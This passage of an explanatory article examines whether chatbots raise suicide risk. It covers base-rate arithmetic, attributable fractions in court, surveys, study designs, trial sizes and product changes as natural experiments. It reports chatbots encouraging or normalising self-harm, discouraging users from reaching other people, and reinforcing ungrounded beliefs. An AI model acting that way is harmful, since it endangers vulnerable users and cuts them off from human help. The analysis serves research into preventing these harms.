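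Incident databases do not give a reliable count of these harms. The OECD's monitor, which collects news stories about AI, had 77 entries on the subject for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories about the risk, three incidents remained. In another database, a single entry based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts helped to raise the harm count from two in 2024 to at least 10,000 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues accept that such databases cannot measure a harm this private, and that researchers need surveys and company data. They also note that a full analysis would subtract any harm that chatbots prevent.

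### Deaths that would follow chatbot use anyway

Even a complete list of deaths after chatbot use would not show that chatbots raise the risk, because many people who die by suicide would have used a chatbot shortly beforehand by coincidence. In 2024, 48,824 people died by suicide in the United States, according to Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*. That is about 939 a week. If 30% of them had used a chatbot in the week they died, then

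939 × 0.30 ≈ 280 deaths a week

would follow chatbot use even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

The 30% is an assumption. Mengesha and colleagues' estimates imply that about a tenth of Americans used a chatbot each week at the start of 2024, and well over half by the end of 2025, although they count someone who uses two chatbots as two people. The table shows how the number changes with the share of people who use chatbots, and what would happen if chatbot use raised the risk by 13%, the average rise after a celebrity's suicide.

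| Share using a chatbot that week | Weekly deaths after use, with no effect | Extra deaths if use raised risk by 13% | Rise in all US suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94 | 12 | 1.3% |
| 30% | 282 | 37 | 3.9% |
| 60% | 563 | 73 | 7.8% |

In the middle row, a real effect would raise the number of deaths a week after chatbot use from 282 to 319. Knowing that each person had used a chatbot would not be enough to identify the 37 extra deaths.

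Many of the people in the table might have used the chatbot only for homework or recipes. The lawsuits concern people who discussed suicide with it, which is much less common, but many of them would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% would mean that 1.35 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Litman estimated that three or four in a hundred people at high risk die by suicide over a couple of years. At that rate, about 450 of these users would die in an average week without any effect from ChatGPT. Most are probably at lower risk than Litman's patients, but even a tenth of his rate would mean about 45 deaths a week, or more than 2,000 a year.

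By December 2025, Freedenthal had counted 11 suicides since March 2023 that news reports linked to a chatbot. These known cases are a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of the deaths that follow chatbot conversations, so we can infer almost nothing from their number about whether chatbots raise or lower the risk of suicide.

Freedenthal makes the same point about her own profession. Roughly 10% of Americans who die by suicide have seen a mental health professional within the previous week, which would be about 4,900 people a year. Few people conclude that therapy causes suicide, because it is obvious that people in distress go to therapists, just as they go to chatbots.

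### From a relative risk to one person's death

Even if researchers established how much chatbots raise the risk of suicide, a court would still have to decide whether a chatbot contributed to one user's death. The usual starting point is the attributable fraction, (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk.

| Relative risk | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|
| 1.13 | 12% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
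| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 80% |

With a relative risk of 1.13, 113 exposed people would die for every 100 who would have died without the exposure. Thirteen of the 113 deaths, or about 12%, would be due to the exposure. If nothing distinguished one death from another, the chance that the exposure caused a particular death would also be about 12%.

In an American civil case, the family usually has to show that its account is more likely true than not. Some courts have taken this to require a relative risk above 2, the level above which the attributable fraction exceeds one half. In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this rule to parents who blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects, holding that their statistical evidence had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. The rule gives judges a clear way to reject claims based on weak associations, and it keeps a company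 from paying for every case when its product caused only a few.

#### Why epidemiologists object

Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the 1980s that the attributable fraction is not the probability of causation. The fraction includes only excess deaths, but an exposure can also contribute to deaths that do not show up as an excess.

An exposure may bring deaths forward. Suppose 100 people would all die by suicide within two years, and a chatbot hastens 60 of those deaths by six months. The two-year total is 100 with or without the chatbot, so the relative risk is 1 and the attributable fraction is zero. But the chatbot contributed to the timing of 60 deaths, and each of those people lost six months in which they might have recovered.

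An exposure may also harm some people and protect others. In the invented example at the start, the chatbot contributed to ten deaths among users under 20 and prevented two, so deaths rose from 20 to 28. The attributable fraction is 8/28, or 29%, but the chatbot contributed to 10 of the 28 deaths, or 36%. Across users of all ages, deaths fell from 100 to 98, so a court that relied on the overall relative risk would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had contributed to no deaths.

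So if the relative risk is accurate, the attributable fraction is the minimum share of cases in the group as a whole to which the exposure contributed. A relative risk above 2 supports the conclusion that the exposure probably contributed to a typical case, but courts are mistaken when they treat a relative risk below 2 as evidence that it probably did not. The attributable fraction can't be treated as a minimum if confounding has inflated the relative risk, which is a serious danger with chatbots.

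#### What a chat log can add

The attributable fraction is also an average for the group, and a log can show that someone was not a typical user. Suppose, again using invented figures, that 1% of at-risk users receive replies that raise their risk fivefold, and the other 99% are unaffected. The relative risk for all at-risk users is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04, and the attributable fraction is 4%. For those who received the dangerous replies, it is 80%. A log that shows which group someone belonged to could therefore change the estimate for that person from 4% to either 80% or zero.

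Nobody has measured the relative risk for particular kinds of reply, so for now judges and juries have to assess the logs directly. Some kinds of content are much stronger evidence than others:

- **Changes of mind.** A log is strong evidence if the person was hesitating, the chatbot argued against waiting or getting help, and the person then wrote that this had persuaded them. It is weaker if they had settled on a plan before raising the subject.
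- **Use of information.** If someone acted on dangerous information that they had only just received from the chatbot, it probably affected how they died. Whether they would otherwise have lived depends on whether they would have looked elsewhere, and whether the delay would have given the crisis time to pass.
- **Lost chances of help.** If someone wrote that they wanted to tell a parent and the chatbot discouraged it, the log records an opportunity that the chatbot helped to close. In Rottenberg's case there is only the absence of a push towards other people, which is harder to judge.

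A death within hours of a chatbot conversation is weaker evidence that the chatbot contributed than it may seem, because a worsening crisis may itself lead someone to use a chatbot more. The order of events within the conversation log is more useful, particularly if suicidal planning began or intensified after a specific reply.

A log also leaves out most of a person's life, which may include an argument, a change of medication or a message from a friend. To judge what would have happened without the chatbot, investigators need medical records and interviews with people who knew the person, as well as the full log. Researchers call this kind of inquiry a psychological autopsy, and the published accounts include almost none.

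### Three views of the same deaths

#### The logs show causation

People who hold this view can point out that nobody demands a relative risk before judging that one person's urging contributed to another's suicide. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her boyfriend, in messages and by phone, to go through with his suicide. The judge found her guilty beyond reasonable doubt by examining what she had communicated and what he did next. If a chatbot's replies were just as direct, it would be odd to insist that they couldn't have made a difference because a machine wrote them.

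This argument is a good one in the cases with the worst logs. California law does not usually require a contributing cause to be the only one, so earlier depression would not by itself defeat a claim. But the argument does not apply to every death that followed a long conversation, and we can't tell from it how common the worst logs are.

#### Suicide is too complex for such blame

Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* makes the opposing case that anyone who blames a chatbot is claiming to know that the crisis would have passed without it, which not even experts can know. Psychiatrists who treat patients for years often fail to see a suicide coming, and about half of people who die by suicide denied suicidal intent in the week or month before their death. One woman whose story the article retells had not been considering suicide until a few hours before her attempt.

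That is a fair warning about confident headlines, but a death can be explained even if no one could have predicted it. Doctors can't predict which smokers will develop lung cancer, yet they know that smoking causes most cases among smokers. A family needs to show only that their relative would probably not have died when they did, not that the despair would have vanished. If suicidal crises can begin and end within hours, as that woman's story suggests, what someone reads during those hours could greatly affect whether they survive.

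#### Unseen rescues outnumber harms

A death can lead to a lawsuit and a news story, while a person who decides to stay alive usually tells few people. Freedenthal collects several accounts from people who credit ChatGPT with saving their lives. One woman showed it her suicide note, and it answered each of her reasons for dying using what she had told it in earlier conversations. Freedenthal also cites a study in which 3% of participants volunteered that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting suicide. If ChatGPT prevented a death in one in every 100,000 of the weekly conversations that OpenAI identified, it would save about 700 people a year, far more than the number of deaths in the lawsuits.

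This could well be true, but the same arithmetic applies to harm. If ChatGPT contributed to a death in one in 50,000 of those conversations, that would be about 1,400 deaths a year, and most would never reach a court or a newspaper. Rottenberg's conversations became known only because a friend asked to see a laptop. Comparing the known deaths with a guessed number of rescues is therefore biased in the chatbot's favour, while counting only the deaths is biased against it.

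## Chatbot users compared with non-users, and randomised trials

Counts of known deaths and guesses about how many suicides chatbots have prevented both lack a comparison group. If chatbots change the risk of self-harm, people who use them should harm themselves more or less often than similar people who don't. Similar people are hard to find because many of those who confide in a chatbot were in distress before they started using it.

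### What users report

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) cites their finding that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged self-harm. *Asking About AI* (Khazem and Rodulfo, 2026), apparently describing the same survey, reports that about one in seven users had encountered self-harm content. These claims differ, because a teenager who asks why people self-harm and gets a careful answer has encountered such content without being encouraged to self-harm.

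It is also unclear whom the percentages describe. *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that 47.1% of chatbot users had experienced at least one harm, but the study's press release gives this as a share of all teenagers surveyed. The harms ranged widely and included requests for uncomfortable personal information (32.3%).

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 higher-risk American adults, recruited online, who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. All had recently had mental health problems, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, a psychiatric emergency or symptoms of a diagnosed condition. Three-quarters said the conversations were often or very often helpful, and 3% said they were often or very often harmful.

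Answers to more specific questions were less positive. Of the respondents, 54% said a chatbot had done at least one of three things: encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. The figure was 44% among people without active suicidal thoughts in the past year and 67% among people with them. Among the 21 who had spent time in a psychiatric hospital, it was 90%. People with and without suicidal ideation reported similar benefits, but those with it reported more reliance on chatbots and more harm.

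The survey doesn't establish that chatbots treat the most vulnerable people worst, because people who are more unwell would report more of these replies even if every user who sent the same message got the same answer. A chatbot can normalise self-harm only if the subject comes up, and someone with delusions gives it more ungrounded beliefs to reinforce. The survey also can't show whether the replies came before or after the suicidal thoughts or the hospital stay. More frequent users did not report more of these replies, so the amount of use alone doesn't explain the pattern.

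Varadarajan and colleagues also found no detectable link between suggestions to seek professional help and contacting a professional. Suggestions to talk to a friend or relative were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. This is a promising lead for designers, although chatbots may make the suggestion more often to users who have mentioned somebody they trust.

In a 2024 study, Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 of them (3%) credited the chatbot with stopping a suicide attempt. These students volunteered this, so a direct question might have produced a higher figure. But everyone in the study had used Replika for at least a month, so the sample probably missed people who had tried it, found it upsetting and stopped using it.

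None of these three surveys can show whether users are at higher or lower risk than non-users, and people who died could not take part.

### Distress and chatbot use go together

Other surveys include non-users. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of Americans aged 12 to 21. Roughly one in five had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and use was more common among those who had recently discussed their mental health with a clinician. An earlier survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, counted anyone who had sought a chatbot's advice or help when "feeling sad, angry, or nervous", a definition broad enough to include someone upset after a bad day at school as well as someone in crisis.

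The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17. According to OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), those who used chatbots when in emotional distress were more likely to have had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide. Some of those attempts may have happened before the student first used a chatbot. The University of Ottawa similarly reports that, among 39,761 Ontario students, the 21% who had turned to a chatbot about their feelings or relationships were more likely to have serious emotional problems and to feel isolated.

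Among adults, the association also appears for AI use in general. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found more depressive symptoms among daily users. Daily users aged 45 to 64 had 50% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The researchers adjusted for social and demographic differences, but this adjustment would not remove the effect of depression that began before the AI use.

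A Stanford study examined what more than 1,000 Character.AI users told their companions. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that users with few friends who turned to the app for friendship had poor well-being. Users who disclosed more about themselves also had worse well-being, whereas disclosing more to other people usually goes with better well-being, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. The researchers suspect this is partly because a chatbot can't share anything of its own in return. But people may also disclose more to a chatbot when their lives are going badly.

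### Two explanations that fit the same survey

Reverse causation, where the supposed effect is really the cause, would here mean that distress leads people to use chatbots. A single survey cannot distinguish this from chatbots causing distress. The table illustrates the problem with an invented town of 1,000 teenagers, 300 of whom take up chatbots in both rows.

| What really happens | Distressed before chatbots arrive | Distressed users in the survey | Distressed non-users in the survey |
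|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots cause distress | 100 | 90 of 300 | 70 of 700 |
| Distressed teenagers seek out chatbots | 160 | 90 of 300 | 70 of 700 |

In the first row, 10% of future users and 10% of future non-users are distressed at the start, and chatbots then make another 60 users distressed. In the second, chatbots have no effect, but 90 of the 160 distressed teenagers start using them, compared with 210 of the other 840. Either way, a survey finds distress in 30% of users and 10% of non-users. A bigger survey would only measure the same gap more precisely. Only the first column differs, so researchers can't tell the two cases apart without knowing how people were doing before they started using chatbots.

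Both explanations can be true at once. Distress might lead a teenager to use a chatbot, which might then make the distress worse, or ease it but still leave the teenager more distressed than other teenagers.

### Following people over time

A few studies have surveyed the same people more than once. Nagata and colleagues describe one that surveyed 3,843 Chinese adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression in the first survey predicted dependence on AI in the second, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This favours reverse causation. However, the researchers measured dependence on AI rather than conversations about suicide, and two widely spaced surveys could easily miss a harm that lasts only days.

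*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. More chatbot use predicted more emotional isolation later when the researchers measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. They describe the analysis as exploratory.

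*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) comes closer to the outcome that matters here. Its researchers matched Reddit users who had taken up AI companions with similar users who had not, and compared how each group's language changed. This method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

Suppose 4% of posts in both groups express suicidal thoughts at first, and the share then rises to 7% among companion users and 5% in the matched group. The estimated effect is (7 − 4) − (5 − 4), or two percentage points. In the study itself, expressions of loneliness and suicidal ideation increased among companion users relative to the matched group. Companion users also wrote more about grief and about other people.

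The method controls for any fixed difference between the groups, including a lifelong tendency to depression. It assumes that without the companions both groups would have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful, because people may download a companion app when their lives are getting worse. If someone starts using one the week after a relationship ends, the method counts the effects of the breakup as effects of the app. Posts are also an imperfect guide to risk, since a person who joins a forum about AI companions may become more willing to write about loneliness without being any lonelier.

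These studies show fairly consistently that distress leads people to use chatbots. The evidence that chatbot use then adds to their distress is less consistent. None of the studies measured suicide attempts. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review published in August by researchers at the helpline service Crisis Text Line, found no prospective research on how chatbot conversations affect young people's suicide risk.

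### What health records contain

Health records can show suicide attempts and hospital stays, but they seldom mention chatbots. Danish researchers searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients from September 2022 to June 2025 for "ChatGPT", "chatbot" and common misspellings. Only 126 patients had a note with any of these terms. In 38 of them, chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for their illness, most often involving delusions, suicidal ideation or eating disorders, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Six of the 38 mainly involved suicidality or self-harm. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that might help, such as for company or to talk through problems.

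The 38 cases don't give a rate of harm, because nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots. Only about one in 430 patients had notes that mentioned chatbots, so the records must have missed most use. The researchers acknowledged that the count also can't show what would have happened to the 38 patients without a chatbot.

Two groups have proposed that clinicians start asking patients about their chatbot use. Khazem and Rodulfo's I-CARE framework would add this to routine suicide-risk assessment, alongside questions about alcohol and drugs, and have clinicians record the answers. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* suggests asking patients whether they have discussed suicidal thoughts with AI, what happened when they turned to it in a crisis, and whether it affected their decisions about seeking help. AWARE is not itself a suicide-risk assessment, so a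 worrying answer should lead to a standard one.

Asking patients about chatbot use would help them straight away, particularly as most young people who use chatbots for mental health advice have not told a clinician. Asking every patient the same questions at every visit would also help research, because the records could then show who used chatbots before a crisis. If clinicians ask only after a suicide attempt, the records will show chatbot use almost only among people who attempted suicide, and chatbots will look dangerous whatever their effect.

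### Comparing a person with themselves

A case-crossover study includes only people who had a crisis, and compares what each person did just before it with what they did at another time. Donald Redelmeier and Robert Tibshirani made the method famous in 1997 with a study of 699 drivers who had mobile phones and had been in a collision. They compared each driver's phone records for the minutes before the crash with those for an earlier period, and estimated that the risk of a collision was about four times as high during or just after a call. Because each driver was compared with themselves, a tendency for reckless drivers to use phones more could not explain the result.

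The same method could use chatbot logs from people who went to hospital after harming themselves. Here are invented figures for 200 such people, using the same weekday a month earlier as the comparison day.

| | Used a chatbot on the comparison day | Did not use one on the comparison day |
|---|---|---|
| Used a chatbot the day before the crisis | 30 | 70 |
| Did not use one the day before the crisis | 30 | 70 |

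People who used a chatbot on both days or on neither provide no information. Of the other 100, 70 used one only before the crisis and 30 only on the comparison day. The estimated odds ratio is 70/30, or about 2.3. When crises are rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so chatbot use seems to more than double the risk of a crisis.

But these figures come from a hypothetical case in which chatbots have no effect. People use a chatbot on 30% of ordinary days and on 50% of days when they are in severe distress, and the distress leads to the crisis. Comparing people with themselves removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as sex, childhood or a long-standing illness. It does not remove the influence of causes that change from day to day, such as distress, which is the most important cause of a suicidal crisis. The method works better for phone use and car crashes,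 since an impending crash seldom prompts a driver to pick up the phone.

A better comparison would be with a day when the same person was equally distressed but had no crisis. In the example, people would then use a chatbot on half of the days of each kind, and the odds ratio would fall to its true value of 1. The researchers would need to match days on distress measured before the conversation began. If they used distress measured afterwards, they would hide any harm the conversation had done by making the person feel worse.

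As a placebo test, researchers could run the same analysis on late-night web searches for recipes or music. If people also make more of these searches before a crisis, sleeplessness or distress probably explains part of the apparent effect of chatbots.

The method also assumes that any effect is brief. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk in chatbot use tends to build over days or weeks. Someone who talked to a companion chatbot every night for six months would have used it on both days and would drop out of the calculation, even if that use had done great harm. Because chatbot use is growing, people will also tend to have used chatbots less on an earlier comparison day. Researchers can correct for that growth by measuring the change in use between the same two dates among people who had no crisis.

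### Diaries and transcripts

Zuromski and colleagues propose following high-risk adolescents, for example after a stay in a psychiatric unit. Several times a day, participants would answer a few questions on a phone about their mood, suicidal thoughts and whether they had turned to a parent, a therapist or a chatbot. They could download and share their chatbot transcripts, or use a version of a public model that the researchers run, which saves every conversation automatically. Sharing transcripts captures the product participants really use but takes more effort. They may behave differently with the researchers' version because the interface is unfamiliar.

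Researchers could then see the order of events within a single day. They could take two afternoons when teenagers reported the same level of distress, only one of which was followed by a chatbot conversation, and compare how the teenagers felt each evening. They could also compare evenings after different kinds of chatbot reply.

In this design, distress can be both a result of today's chatbot use and a cause of tomorrow's, so adjusting for every distress score would remove part of any effect that chatbots have through distress. James Robins, one of the critics of the attributable fraction, developed methods for this problem. One gives more weight to days on which a person did something unusual given their recent history, such as staying off the chatbot when very distressed, so that chatbot use is no longer correlated with earlier distress in the weighted data. This works only if the researchers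 have measured everything important that influences both use and risk. For example, the estimate would still be biased if arguments with a parent affected both and no diary question covered them.

People may also stop answering when they feel worst, which is when their answers matter most. With access to hospital records, researchers could at least see what happened to them. About 16% of people treated in hospital for self-harm harm themselves again within a year, so about 80 people in a study of 500 such patients would be expected to do so. That is enough to detect a large effect but not a modest one.

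### Linking logs to health records

A larger study could link companies' chat logs to hospital and death records. It would not rely on participants' memory and could include enough people to study suicide attempts. Researchers usually have either chat logs or health data, but not both. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux and colleagues, 2026) used data from a parental monitoring product to analyse what 3,363 young people typed into AI apps. It found that messages seeking emotional support were longer than most. The researchers could not see the chatbots' replies and had no measure of the children's mental health, so they call for research that includes both.

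Such a study would need software to sort the conversations, because nobody could read millions of them by hand. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) tested a language model on 100 conversations written by clinicians. The model detected every case in which the user showed signs of self-harm, but only 74% of those in which the simulated AI therapist responded badly to such signs. At that rate, a linked study would count about a quarter of bad replies as good, which would make bad replies look less harmful than they were.

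False alarms would be a bigger problem in real logs, where conversations about suicide are rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users, or 150 in every 100,000, show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the software caught all 150 but also wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would add 999 people, and only 13% of those flagged would have shown such signs. A test on 100 conversations is far too small to rule out an error rate of 1%.

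Linking also relies on the people who agree to it resembling those who don't, and on the logs covering most of their chatbot use. Someone who talks to ChatGPT about homework and to a companion app about suicide would look unexposed in OpenAI's logs. More data doesn't remove confounding, so researchers would still need to know how each person was doing before using chatbots.

### Randomised trials so far

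Random assignment removes the problem because distress can't influence which group a person joins. The best-known trial of a therapy chatbot tested Therabot, developed by clinicians and engineers at Dartmouth College. Michael Heinz and colleagues (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks of Therabot or to a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, on a scale from 0 to 27.

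That is a large difference, but people on a waiting list know they are not being treated, which tends to make a treatment look better. The trial also excluded actively suicidal people. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something Therabot had written. The trial therefore tested a specialist chatbot together with human supervision. Diel and colleagues point out that most of the reported harm has come from general-purpose chatbots that people use without a clinician's supervision.

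In a larger trial by MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomised 981 people to different ways of using a general-purpose chatbot for four weeks. Participants used either text or one of two voices, and talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. The researchers found no overall effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

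That last finding is a correlation, because the trial did not randomise the amount of use, though news reports have often treated it as experimental evidence of harm. Lonelier people may have chosen to talk for longer, and studies of viewers who chose whether to finish *13 Reasons Why* have the same problem. Every participant also had a chatbot, so the trial could compare kinds of conversation but not chatbot use with no use.

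Other experiments do compare people who used a chatbot with people who didn't. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching YouTube. In another trial, 183 people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with a companion or playing word games, and the two groups' social lives and relationships did not differ significantly afterwards. A companion could easily comfort people for an evening without changing much over three weeks. We can't infer much from either result about what happens to someone who relies on a companion for a year.

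These trials could not have detected an effect on suicide attempts, even if their researchers had counted them. The table shows how many attempts to expect if 1% of people attempt suicide each year.

| Trial | People | Follow-up | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 | 8 weeks | 0.3 |
| MIT and OpenAI | 981 | 4 weeks | 0.8 |
| Companion or word games | 183 | 3 weeks | 0.1 |

Excluding people at high risk would make the true numbers even lower. A trial with no attempts in either group is therefore no evidence that a chatbot is safe for suicidal users. Varadarajan and colleagues note that clinical trials in this field tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions, so the best evidence largely omits the people whose safety is most in question.

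### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose that access to a chatbot raised the risk of a suicide attempt by 14%, the size of Felton's estimate for girls' hospital visits after *13 Reasons Why*. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of significance, each of two equal groups would need

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the risk without the chatbot, p₂ is the risk with it, and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. If 1% of people attempt suicide in a year without the chatbot and 1.14% do so with it, the calculation is

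n = 7.85 × (0.00990 + 0.01127) ÷ 0.0014² ≈ 85,000

| Outcome within a year | Risk without the chatbot | Risk with a 14% rise | People in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death by suicide, general population | 14 per 100,000 | 16 per 100,000 | 6.1 million |
| Suicide attempt, general population | 1% | 1.14% | 85,000 |
| Suicide attempt, a group at raised risk | 5% | 5.7% | 16,000 |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment | 16% | 18.2% | 4,400 |

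No academic team could run a trial with 12 million people. A large company could conceivably run one with 170,000, and a national health service could run one with about 9,000 recent hospital patients. The smallest trial would include the people for whom the answer matters most, but its results might not apply to everyone else.

These numbers assume that people do as the researchers ask. If half of the group assigned no chatbot used another one with the same effect, the group's average risk would rise to 1.07%, and the trial would need about 350,000 people in each group instead of 85,000. Chatbots are now built into phones and search engines, so keeping thousands of people away from them for a year may be impossible. Keeping people away would also raise an ethical problem if chatbots protect some of them.

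### Randomising safeguards

A company could avoid that difficulty by giving everyone a chatbot and randomising how it responds when a user mentions suicide. This would show which response is safer, so the company could act on the result, but it would not show whether chatbots as a whole raise or lower risk.

It is still unclear how a chatbot should respond to someone in crisis. Zuromski and colleagues suggest testing whether it should explore what is stopping a young person from getting help, and whether it should connect them directly to a human counsellor instead of giving a phone number. They cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line after a referral, and some found the referral distressing. In *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, an audit of 28 patients at a Nigerian clinic, three said their suicidal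 thoughts had worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject or dismiss them. A cautious reply that ends the conversation could therefore do harm. There is good evidence that text-based crisis services staffed by humans bring short-term relief, but not that they reduce suicidal thoughts or attempts.

A trial that randomises people to two chatbot versions can mislead if it compares only users who disclose suicidal thoughts, because the version can affect how many people disclose. Suppose each version has 10,000 users, and ten in each group later go to hospital for self-harm, all of whom had disclosed suicidal thoughts to the chatbot. One version asks more direct questions, so 200 of its users disclose such thoughts, compared with 100 for the other. Among users who disclosed, 5% of those using the first version and 10% of those using the second would have gone to hospital, although neither version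 is safer. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing everyone assigned to each version, or by randomising people only after they disclose.

Anna Mueller's ethical objection to an experiment with *13 Reasons Why* would also rule out a trial that gave suicidal people a chatbot known to respond dangerously. The objection has less force against a trial comparing two responses when clinicians consider both acceptable and disagree about which is better. Companies already change how their chatbots respond to suicidal users, and without a comparison group nobody learns whether a change helped. If no trial is run, all users may get the worse response.

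Consent is harder, because people in suicidal crisis can't be expected to read a consent form. An experiment on them would also deserve far closer scrutiny than the one that caused a public outcry against Facebook in 2014, in which researchers altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 users' news feeds without specifically asking them. A company could instead ask users to join in advance, when they are well, and get parents' permission for minors. Those who agreed might differ from those who refused, but the comparison would still be fair, because everyone in both randomised groups would have agreed.

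An independent board should see the results as they come in and have the power to stop the trial if one group is doing clearly worse. Both groups should have a route to human help throughout, even though this might shrink the difference in outcomes between them. The company should commit beforehand to publishing the results, because it would otherwise have good reason to keep quiet about a safeguard that failed.

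## Changes to chatbot products as natural experiments

Companies seldom run randomised trials of safeguards that outsiders can study, but they often change their products. If a change reaches many users on a known date, researchers can treat that date like the release of *13 Reasons Why* and check whether self-harm rose or fell afterwards. The ideal change would be sudden, affect many people who confide in the chatbot and leave them without a close substitute. Its timing should also be unrelated to users' distress.

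### Events that could serve as a release date

Four recent changes come closest.

| Event | What changed for users | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025 | Minors lost free conversation with characters | Videos and stories on the same app, other chatbots, or an account with a false age |
| OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and again in February 2026 | ChatGPT users lost a model that some treated as a friend | Newer ChatGPT models |
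| The US government made Anthropic withdraw two models from 12 June to 1 July 2026 | Users lost the company's most advanced models for 19 days | Anthropic's other models and other companies' chatbots |
| OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026 | Accounts known or suspected to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds gained new safeguards | An account with an adult's age |

The Character.AI change looks the most promising, because it took a companion away from the age group of most concern. But the company phased it in over four weeks. It announced the change on 29 October, limited minors to two hours a day and lowered that limit over the following weeks, Fortune (2025) reported. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* adds that the company gave teenagers lists of other forums and mental health resources. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, a study of young people's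 use of the app, notes that it was easy to sign up with a false age, so some teenagers probably never lost access.

Free ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o about six months before paying users did. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, then restored GPT-4o to paying users after a backlash, as *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites OpenAI's notices of 29 January and 13 February 2026 about retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether. Researchers could in principle compare the two groups, but hospital records do not show who pays for ChatGPT. Both groups also still had access to a chatbot, so the comparison could show only whether one model was safer than another.

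The Anthropic withdrawal has the best timing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to force it, so the date had nothing to do with users' mental health. The models also came back, so any effect should appear in mid-June and disappear in July, a pattern few coincidences would produce. But Anthropic's other models stayed available, and probably few people in distress depended on the two that were withdrawn.

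Outages are sudden and unplanned, but they are too short to reveal a change in suicide attempts. In five hours, the American hospitals in a national monitoring system would record about 23 suspected suicide attempts by 12- to 17-year-olds on average, and chance alone could make that number as low as 14 or as high as 32. Existing studies of people going without a chatbot don't help much either. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) analysed the diaries of ten of the South Korean workers who were asked to do without one for four days. The researchers chose people who relied on chatbots for tasks and did not study emotional dependence.

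A national ban lasts longer, but people find ways round it. Italians lost access to ChatGPT for about four weeks in April 2023 after the country's data protection authority intervened. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered, and that more people used tools to bypass the block. Few Italians were probably confiding in ChatGPT so soon after its launch, so the ban is a poor test of the chatbot's effect on self-harm.

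### What happened on Reddit

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 changes that disrupted people's relationships with AI companions between February 2023 and May 2026, including changes at Character.AI and the withdrawal of GPT-4o. For the 19 changes with a clear date and enough data, it analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Software classified each post or comment for signs of suicidal thoughts, loneliness and other distress. An interrupted time series model used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for wider changes in what people were posting.

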